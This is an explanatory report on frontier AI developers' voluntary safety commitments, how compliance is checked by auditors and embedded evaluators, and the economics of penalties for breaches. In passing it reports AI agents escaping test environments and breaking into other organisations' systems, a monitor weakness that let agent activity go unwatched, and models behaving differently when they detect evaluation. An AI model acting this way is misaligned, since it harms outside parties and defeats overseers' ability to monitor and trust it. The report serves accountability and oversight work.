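# Enforcing the voluntary commitments of frontier AI developers

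## What have frontier AI developers promised, and what would it mean to enforce a promise?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, these companies and a few dozen others have publicly promised to let outsiders test their models for safety, protect the models from theft, publish the test results and, in a few cases, hold back a model that turns out to be too dangerous. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, meaning that no law required the company to make them.

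Governments brokered the most prominent commitments, partly as a stopgap until legislation arrived. That may be why the texts describe at length what a company will do but contain almost nothing on what happens if it doesn't. A company that breaks a contract can be taken to court, whereas one that breaks a voluntary commitment may face criticism if anyone notices. Outside reviewers have found compliance to be patchy. Whether a commitment could be enforced more firmly depends first on its wording, since some are precise enough for a breach to be identified and others are so vague that it is hard to say what would count as one.

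### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced that seven companies had agreed to a set of safety commitments. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the copy of the announcement in HSToday's *Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies Make Voluntary Commitments to Manage the Risks*. Eight more joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

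The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* has eight items. The companies committed to red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to behave harmfully, and to sharing information about risks with governments and each other. They also agreed to guard unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who report flaws, and develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images. They agreed to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limits and safety tests. The last two items concern research on societal risks and the use of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer.

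Breaches of some of these commitments would be much easier to prove than others. It is easy to check whether a report on a new model exists, but hard to see how anyone would prove that a company had failed to "prioritize research on societal risks". The commitments are also narrower than the headline items suggest. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only generative models more powerful overall than the company's own current best, and the red-teaming promise covers only "major public releases". That promise therefore excludes any model a company uses only internally, however capable it is.

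The companies said they intended to keep the commitments in effect until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The clause does not specify which country's regulations count or who decides whether they cover the same issues. EU rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so a company could argue that part of its promise has lapsed. The document provides no reviewer, complaints procedure or consequence for breaching a commitment that is still in force.

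### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

The next round was international. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed again. The newcomers were xAI, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

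What Seoul added was the idea of a threshold. Each signatory would define in advance the level of risk that it would regard as intolerable, explain how it had chosen that level, and set out what it would do if a model reached it. "In the extreme", the signatories committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the threshold. This is a much stronger undertaking than anything in the White House list. It also rests on a line that each company draws for itself, with input from governments "as appropriate". (The Seoul text uses the word "breach" for a model crossing a threshold. That is a different event from a company breaking a commitment: a developer whose model crosses a threshold, and who then does what it promised to do, has broken nothing.)

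The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a risk threshold. A few companies already had one. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework days before the Seoul summit. Meta published its own in February 2025.

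The frameworks make the general promise specific, for instance by naming a capability, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and listing the safeguards that must accompany it. They have no fixed term, and each company wrote its own and can rewrite it, as several have done. Where the frameworks address breaches, they mostly rely on measures inside the company. Since October 2024, for example, Anthropic's policy has included a channel for staff to report suspected noncompliance anonymously.

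The Seoul commitments allow such rewriting. The signatories' approaches "may evolve", and a company that changes its approach is to explain why in a public update. The commitments have no end date and no sanction for breaking them. One of the text's three headings concerns accountability, but the paragraph under it is about internal governance, roles and resources. Under another paragraph, companies are to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether the companies follow their own frameworks. Read literally, that paragraph could be satisfied by a company explaining that no outsider does.

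### The EU Code of Practice

Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the duties it covers are law. Independent experts drafted the Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to spell out how companies could meet duties that the EU's AI Act already imposes on suppliers of general-purpose models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed in the summer of 2025. At that point xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

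That chapter applies to the most capable models. Its signatories agree to write and follow a safety framework, assess severe risks before placing a model on the European market, and report serious incidents. Under the Act, a company can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. The Code carries no fines, but a company that ignores it may well have also broken the Act, which does. A company that leaves the Code loses a convenient way to prove compliance but keeps all its legal duties, whereas leaving the other commitments removes the obligation itself.

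### The Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the most recent commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". (Trump has ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple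 AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, so the accord does not include Microsoft or Amazon, which had joined both earlier rounds of commitments.

The Accord is about a page long. It provides for four "layers of controls and audits", which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces:

1. Each company implements "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
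2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

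The preamble, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), also uses the phrase "as intended", and in both places the intention appears to be the company's own. An auditor who followed the third layer to the letter would check whether the controls work as the company designed them. Under the Accord, nobody has the job of judging whether that design is good enough. The Accord also contains no risk thresholds, no promise to hold a model back and no requirement to publish an audit. Compared with Seoul, the companies promised more about who checks their work and much less about what they would refrain from doing.

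The Accord has no end date. Its signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but they committed to the steps whether or not the law ever requires them, so a new statute would not end their promise, though it might end the 2023 commitments. The agreement sets out no penalties for breach and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model, as Outlook India explained. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which in practice means political and reputational pressure.

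Because the Accord has no breach clause, some people worry that nothing will happen to a company that ignores it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an otherwise friendly analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the lack of written limits gives the executive branch wide latitude to punish companies with little justification. It raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could act against a company that fails to keep its public promise. But nobody has settled which body decides whether a control is "robust", whether a clean audit protects a company from legal action, or whether sanctions would be only financial. Both worries seem reasonable, and a clause defining breach and its consequences would partly address both.

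On 3 December 2026, administration officials met the companies to set dates. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which the Accord had listed. The White House then issued a statement in which the verbs vary. The table is based on CNA's report (2026).

| Date | Step | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "agreed to" |
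| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process to implement internal controls | "agreed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for internal controls in place | "committed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review the company's compliance with the Accord | "will aim to" |

A company has broken its promise if it has no external auditor on 1 January 2027 or no minimum standards on 1 February. If its board committee has not met by then, it may not have broken a promise, provided that it tried. The softest wording therefore applies to the only step that checks compliance with the Accord. The Accord itself firmly commits companies to designating such a committee, but sets no date. The commitment in the second row is also weaker than it looks, because a company can announce a process for implementing controls well before any controls exist. All four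 items come from the White House's account of a meeting. The companies signed the Accord, but nothing indicates that they also signed the dates.

These commitments are at least public. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Trump to release a separate voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier AI systems (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). If companies have made promises under that framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies keep them.

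### One broken promise

Suppose a developer publicly promises that an outside laboratory will test each of its frontier models before release, then releases a new model without the test while the promise is still in force. The developer has breached its commitment, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

A penalty is a sanction for a breach, which the developer owes even if it later complies. Suppose the penalty is a $50 million fine. If the developer hires the laboratory on 2 June and the model passes every test, the developer still owes the $50 million. The fine alone does not get the model tested or withdrawn. Its main use is to deter the developer in May, when it is deciding whether to skip the test. Deterrence means preventing a breach by making its expected cost exceed its expected gain. The expected cost depends on the size of the fine and the detection probability, which is the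 chance that someone discovers the breach, proves it and imposes the sanction. A huge fine will not deter the developer much if it never expects to pay.

A remedy brings the developer back into compliance or offsets the continuing harm, and it stops once the developer complies. A regulator might order the developer to suspend access to the model until the laboratory reports its results, after which the developer would owe nothing more. It might first give the developer a compliance period, say thirty days, to arrange the test and avoid the suspension. A suspension directly stops people from using the untested model, which the fine could not do. But the test still comes after the launch, and the developer keeps whatever it gained by launching first.

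Suppose instead that on 31 May the developer posts a notice on its website stating that it no longer commits to outside testing, and on 1 June it releases the model. The public faces the same risk as in the previous case. But the notice is a withdrawal, the open ending or weakening of a commitment, so the release breaches nothing. There is therefore no offence to fine and no commitment for the remedy to restore. If withdrawal carries no penalty, a developer can escape either sanction by posting a notice and accepting some bad publicity, unless the original promise included terms on how to end it, such as a notice period.

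Whether the release on 1 June would break a promise depends on which of the real texts applies. The White House commitments include external red-teaming of major releases, so the release would probably breach them if the model was more powerful than the company's previous best. A lawyer could still dispute this, because the July 2023 announcement specified testing before release but the red-teaming item in the published list does not. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment but to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so an internal assessment might be enough. The EU Code calls for independent outside evaluators but has exceptions, for example where a company has searched and found nobody qualified. Under the Accord, the outsider examines the company's controls and need not look at any particular model before its release, so skipping the test would not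 be a breach.

Whether the notice on 31 May broke a promise would again depend on which commitments the developer had signed. A Seoul signatory that dropped outside testing would have complied if it published its reasons, but would have broken its promise to explain if it said nothing. A White House signatory would have gone back on its stated intention to keep the commitments until regulation arrived. The Accord has no terms on leaving.

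## How often are the promises kept, and who finds out when they are not?

The fullest check on the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all 16 signatories on how much of each promise they had publicly shown they were keeping. The average score was 53%. A company that kept a promise but said nothing about it scored zero for that promise.

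### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues used the wording of the eight commitments to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Red-teaming, for instance, became three indicators: whether the company tested its models internally, whether it brought in outsiders, and whether the tests covered the risks listed in the text. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion and attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording.

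OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 13.3%. Companies did worst on securing their model weights. The study's abstract gives an average of 17% for that commitment, with 11 companies on zero, but its results section gives 22.9%. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which is among the zeros in the text but has 100% in the table of scores. On either figure, most signatories had not published adequate evidence that they protected their weights. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but at least one company had met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

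The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, against 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the cut-off, so signing earlier probably explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. That seems plausible, since six of the seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety at the largest developers, and the seventh, Inflection, scored only 36.7%.

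The scores can understate or overstate compliance. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything, so a low score on the others may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than a breach. The average of 92.2% for marking AI-generated audio and images is inflated because companies that make no such models received the points automatically.

The study also has no scores from before July 2023 and does not compare these companies with similar ones that made no commitments, so it cannot show that the commitments changed what anyone did. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards such reporting even without a commitment.

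### Scoring Seoul and the safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments contain one promise that anybody can check, which is to publish a safety framework by February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, up from an original sixteen, had not done so by late that year. The eight included all three Chinese signatories. This record gives little reason for confidence that companies keep the promises that are harder to check.

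The other twelve developers published frameworks of very uneven quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A framework combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

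These scores measure what the frameworks promise, so a company that scored 54% could be keeping fewer of its commitments than one that scored 34%. Stelling and colleagues add that phrases such as "as appropriate" often make it hard to determine whether a company has kept a commitment. Outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), partly because there are no standardised external audits.

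### How a breach comes to light

There are six main routes, and the detection probability depends on how well they work.

| Route | What it can reveal | Who pays | Who receives the findings | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Anything the developer has noticed | The developer | Whoever the developer chooses to tell | Breaches the developer has missed or prefers to hide |
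| Outside testers and auditors | The model, or the controls and records the developer opens to them | Usually the developer, sometimes the tester's own funders | Management or the board, and sometimes the public | Promises outside the agreed scope |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems, documents and staff, within agreed limits | The developer or the evaluator's own funders | The developer and, after redactions, the public | Promises that depend on withheld information or excluded systems |
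| Whistleblowers | Whatever their job exposes them to | Nobody, though the employee may risk a career | Management, a regulator or the press | Promises that other teams carry out |
| Watchdog groups | Public documents and releases | Donors | The public | Internal promises, such as protecting weights |
| Incidents that outsiders notice | Harm that reaches someone else | The victim, at first | The victim, then perhaps the public | Breaches that cause no visible harm, such as a skipped test |

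Self-reporting has the widest potential reach, but companies tend to assess themselves generously. Salesforce, for example, counted its bug bounty programme towards its White House commitments, although Wang and colleagues found nothing specifying that the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic publishes a page listing each of its commitments alongside what it has done, which at least gives outsiders specific claims to test. Honest companies also miss problems. Some of the incidents in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems during testing initially went undetected.

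Watchdog groups can compare what a company promised with what it published, provided they know which promise is in force. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks and found that three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, developers did not clearly identify 64% of material changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. They failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. An AI model did the first round of coding and Zhu was the only human coder, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. A watchdog that relied on the developers' announcements could easily accuse a developer of breaching a commitment it had already dropped.

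Incidents can be impossible to hide, but they can reveal a breach only after harm has been done. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. An incident also doesn't prove that a developer broke a promise, because the developer may have run every test it promised to run and still caused the harm.

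Until recently, most outside testers worked remotely on a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models for a living and would gain from deeper access, but the argument looks sound. A tester who sees only the finished model can confirm that an external test took place, but learns almost nothing about how the company guards its weights or uses its models internally.

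### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works within a developer, usually on site, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first trial, a small one in March 2026. One person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting caused the monitoring system to misclassify the agents' activity, making it much less likely that anyone would monitor that activity. Someone testing the model from outside would probably not have found this.

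The second trial followed the Hugging Face attack. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September the chief executives of both companies promised to go further. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The companies have since carried out their pledges quite differently.

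Anthropic began giving six METR employees access on 15 October. They received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted text. The company also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the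 company's approval to publish.

That risk report shows what a reader of internal documents can add. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called an overall speed-up of more than two plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been literally true, but outsiders without access to the private version could not have known how close it was to being false.

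OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with METR and three other organisations.

- Apollo Research is to place six people inside the company for four months, to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out.
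- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, under a preliminary agreement, to test its monitoring.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The limits at OpenAI are tighter than at Anthropic. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but not because it is unflattering. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule makes the team a poor route for whistleblowers.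 Charnock and colleagues had suggested that staff might tell on-site evaluators about concerns they had not raised with management, but that is much less likely if the evaluators must involve OpenAI first.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

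Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of employee-level access, though it plausibly satisfies the weaker audit promise in the Accord. Based on the access described so far, he seems right that Altman's September pledge remains unmet. But OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it can say the rest is still to come. Without a deadline or a definition of "employee-like", critics will struggle to prove a breach, even though the terms are largely public.

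Better access would still leave two problems, the first of which is staffing. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

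The other problem is that recent models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated and behave differently. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that full access to weights and training logs does not resolve this. An evaluator with the right records can still establish that a company ran a promised test. It is much harder to establish whether the company kept a model's risks below its threshold, as the Seoul signatories promised, if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

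### Can a company choose its own auditor?

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who evaluates them, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control in negotiations over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. This is evidence of pressure, but it does not establish that any evaluator has softened a finding.

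Good publication terms help a candid evaluator tell readers what it was unable to check, but they do little about leniency, because an evaluator can still decide not to look very hard. METR can contest Anthropic's redactions, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something its employees said, Apollo can report the refusal, but it cannot publish the information itself without independent evidence.

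Another reply is that Anthropic pays directly for the work of Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. Anthropic has also discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funding, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture appears to fail that test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a lower bar, that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

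Charnock and colleagues also suggest cooling-off periods before an evaluator can join a competitor, mainly to protect trade secrets. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. A similar rule for AI evaluators would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient report with a job. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

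The company can still choose its evaluator and end the arrangement. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before an evaluator publishes. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the findings that matter most. They recommend that evaluators keep editorial control, publish at least quarterly and take serious unresolved concerns to the board, and eventually to a government body if other mechanisms fail. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead of to the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. The agency would then learn of a breach even if the company wanted to keep it quiet, although the company might still have picked the auditor.

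## When does a penalty deter a first breach?

Better auditors make it more likely that someone discovers a breach. Whether the prospect of a penalty deters a developer's first breach also depends on the size of the penalty, the bad publicity and what the developer stands to gain from it. Economists have a simple way of combining these factors.

### Becker's model

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from the best other use of their time and money. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain or lose. Becker meant the model to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery. It seems to suit companies at least as well as individuals, since companies often calculate what a decision will earn.

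Suppose an offence brings in an income of Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is equivalent to losing a sum f. The offender ends up with Y − f if convicted and with Y otherwise, which averages out at Y − pf. Someone who cares only about the average will offend if Y − pf is more than they could earn honestly. For a developer, with the effects of bad publicity added, the condition for deterrence is:

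p × F + R > g

- g is the gain from breaching compared with keeping the promise. It includes extra revenue from an earlier launch, the saved cost of the test and any lasting lead over competitors.
- F is the penalty, in money.
- p is the detection probability. It can be low even when each stage is likely to succeed. If the chances of discovery, proof and sanction are 70%, 60% and 60%, p is only about 0.25.
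- R is the loss of reputation and business. It stands outside the multiplication because customers and staff may leave even if no regulator ever acts. It is therefore an average that already allows for the chance that nobody finds out.

R can be large. *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack, 2007), a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes research in which poor environmental performance lowered companies' market value, and companies whose share price fell went on to release fewer toxic chemicals. AI customers may not care as much about a skipped safety test, particularly if the model works well.

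All four quantities are estimates that the developer makes in advance, so a regulator that catches most breaches will deter few if developers believe it catches hardly any.

The condition also assumes that the developer is indifferent to risk. Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to a harsher punishment than to an equal percentage rise in the chance of conviction, and that people who like risk do the opposite. Judges tend to think that certainty deters more than severity. In Becker's model, that would imply that offenders like risk, which may be truer of some founders of AI companies than of the managers of a large public company.

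### A skipped test, with numbers

Suppose a developer has promised an outside test of each new model and is thinking of skipping one. All the figures in this example are assumptions. The developer has annual revenue of $60 billion, skipping the test lets it release the model 30 days early, and having the model on sale raises its revenue by 5% on those days. Thirty days' revenue is about $4.93 billion, and 5% of that is about $247 million, which is g. (Strictly, g should be profit. The figure is too high if the extra customers are expensive to serve, and too low if they stay after the 30 days.)

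If R is zero and p is 0.25, the penalty must exceed $247 million divided by 0.25, or about $986 million. A fine of $50 million would leave the developer $197 million ahead even if the developer were certain to be fined. The table shows how the required penalty changes with p and R.

| Detection probability (p) | Penalty needed if R is zero | If R is $100 million | If R is $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
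| 0.05 | $4,932 million | $2,932 million | $932 million |
| 0.25 | $986 million | $586 million | $186 million |
| 0.50 | $493 million | $293 million | $93 million |
| 0.90 | $274 million | $163 million | $52 million |

Doubling p halves the required penalty. When p is 0.25, each extra dollar of R reduces the required penalty by four dollars, because R is already an average loss, while the developer has only a one-in-four chance of paying the fine. If R is above $247 million, no penalty is needed. A legislature that sets a maximum fine is therefore implicitly guessing how often regulators will catch a breach and how much customers will mind.

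Raising F looks cheaper than raising p, because investigators cost money, whereas a fine mostly moves money from the developer to the government. Becker found that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch almost none of them and punish those few very severely. But at a detection probability of one in a thousand, deterring the developer in the example would take a fine of $247 billion, about four times its annual revenue. Becker also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe, in which case raising F lowers p.

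### Where the formula breaks down

A developer cannot pay more than it has. Suppose that launching early would give it a lasting advantage worth $12 billion. With p at 0.25 and R at zero, the fine would have to exceed $48 billion to deter it. If the developer could raise only $20 billion before going bankrupt, its expected loss from the fine would be at most $5 billion, and raising the fine above $20 billion would not deter it any further.

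Companies can also arrange to have less to lose. Shimshack cites a study of about 2,000 chemical facilities in which subsidiaries released toxic chemicals at higher rates than other plants, possibly because liability rules protect their parent companies. This is suggestive, since the subsidiaries may have differed in other ways. But a developer could presumably limit its own losses by putting a risky project in a company with few assets, unless the law also made the parent liable.

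The formula also leaves out harm to everybody else. If skipping the test adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $100 billion, the expected harm is $1 billion, about four times the developer's gain of $247 million. Making the developer liable for accidents would help, but if it can pay only $20 billion, its expected bill is $200 million. It would still gain $47 million on average by skipping the test, and outsiders would bear $800 million of uncompensated expected harm.

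A fine for the breach itself can do better, because the developer owes it whether or not an accident happens. With p at 0.25, a $1 billion fine would be enough, and the developer could afford it. This is a good reason to penalise developers for skipping tests instead of waiting for accidents the tests might have prevented. But such a fine works only where the gain from the breach is modest. If no fine the developer could afford would outweigh the gain, it will go ahead however much harm it expects to cause other people.

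A fine may also fail to deter a breach because the company pays it but managers decide whether to breach. Suppose an executive owns 0.1% of the company and will receive a $5 million bonus for launching on time. A fine of $986 million would cost that executive about $1 million in lost share value, or $250,000 on average if p is 0.25. The executive would therefore expect to profit from a breach that loses money for shareholders. A founder who owned 20% would bear about $197 million of the same fine, so the problem is worse in companies run by hired managers.

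Delay also weakens a penalty. If the developer discounts future costs at 10% a year and pays the fine three years after the breach, the fine must rise from $986 million to about $1.3 billion to have the same effect. At a discount rate of 30%, which might suit a company that expects to grow very fast, it must rise to about $2.2 billion. The executive in the previous example may also have spent the bonus and left the company before the fine is paid.

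A race between developers can raise the penalty needed to deter a breach. A developer may believe that a 30-day lead would add one percentage point to its chance of dominating a market worth $1 trillion. That makes g about $10 billion, and with p at 0.25 the penalty must exceed $40 billion. If the developer thinks that the first company to reach some level of capability will win nearly everything, no penalty may be large enough.

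The gain from breaching also depends on what competitors do. A developer that expects the others to skip their tests may skip its own to avoid falling behind, but it has less reason to if it expects regulators to punish every developer that does so. A penalty can therefore be smaller if it covers every serious competitor rather than a single company. That includes foreign competitors, which are hard for a national regulator to reach.

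Finally, some breaches are unintentional. In a survey of Danish livestock farmers that Shimshack describes, those who knew the rules well had compliance levels 28% higher than those who did not. If a developer's staff have forgotten a promise or never heard of it, they won't weigh p × F + R before breaking it. The prospect of a fine might still persuade the developer's managers to keep a list of what they have promised.

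### Sanctions on executives

Personal sanctions most directly address the problem that managers don't bear the company's fine. The sanction might be a fine that the executive pays personally, the loss of a bonus, a ban on running companies or, for serious offences, prison. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, can bar people from serving as directors or officers of public companies.

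These sanctions also need to account for the probability of detection. Taking back the $5 million bonus would not deter the executive in the example, who would still keep it three times out of four. A personal fine would have to exceed about $19 million. Unless the law prevented it, the company could cancel the fine's effect by reimbursing the executive or buying insurance. A ban or a prison sentence is much harder to reimburse. Becker pointed out that people who could earn more outside prison lose more by being in it, so even a short sentence might weigh heavily on a highly paid executive.

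Personal sanctions partly solve the problem of a company that can't pay a large enough fine, because the chief executive of a bankrupt company can still be banned from the industry or imprisoned. They also help somewhat when penalties are delayed, since a ban can still apply to someone who has changed jobs and sold their shares. They are no more likely than corporate fines to match a $100 billion loss to outsiders, although they may prevent the breach that would cause it.

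A breach is harder to deter when developers are racing each other. A founder who believes that being first will change the course of history may accept a serious risk of prison. But the founder needs other people to carry out the decision, and a head of safety without those ambitions may refuse to approve a release if the penalty would fall on them personally.

However, prosecutors would have to prove who was responsible, which is usually harder than proving that the company skipped a test. Executives may also avoid finding out what their staff are doing. Requiring a named executive to confirm in writing that each promised test has taken place would reduce both problems.

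### When a fine works as a price

The best-known evidence that a penalty can backfire comes from Israeli day-care centres. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., but parents often arrived late, so a teacher had to wait with their children. The contract did not specify any consequence for lateness.

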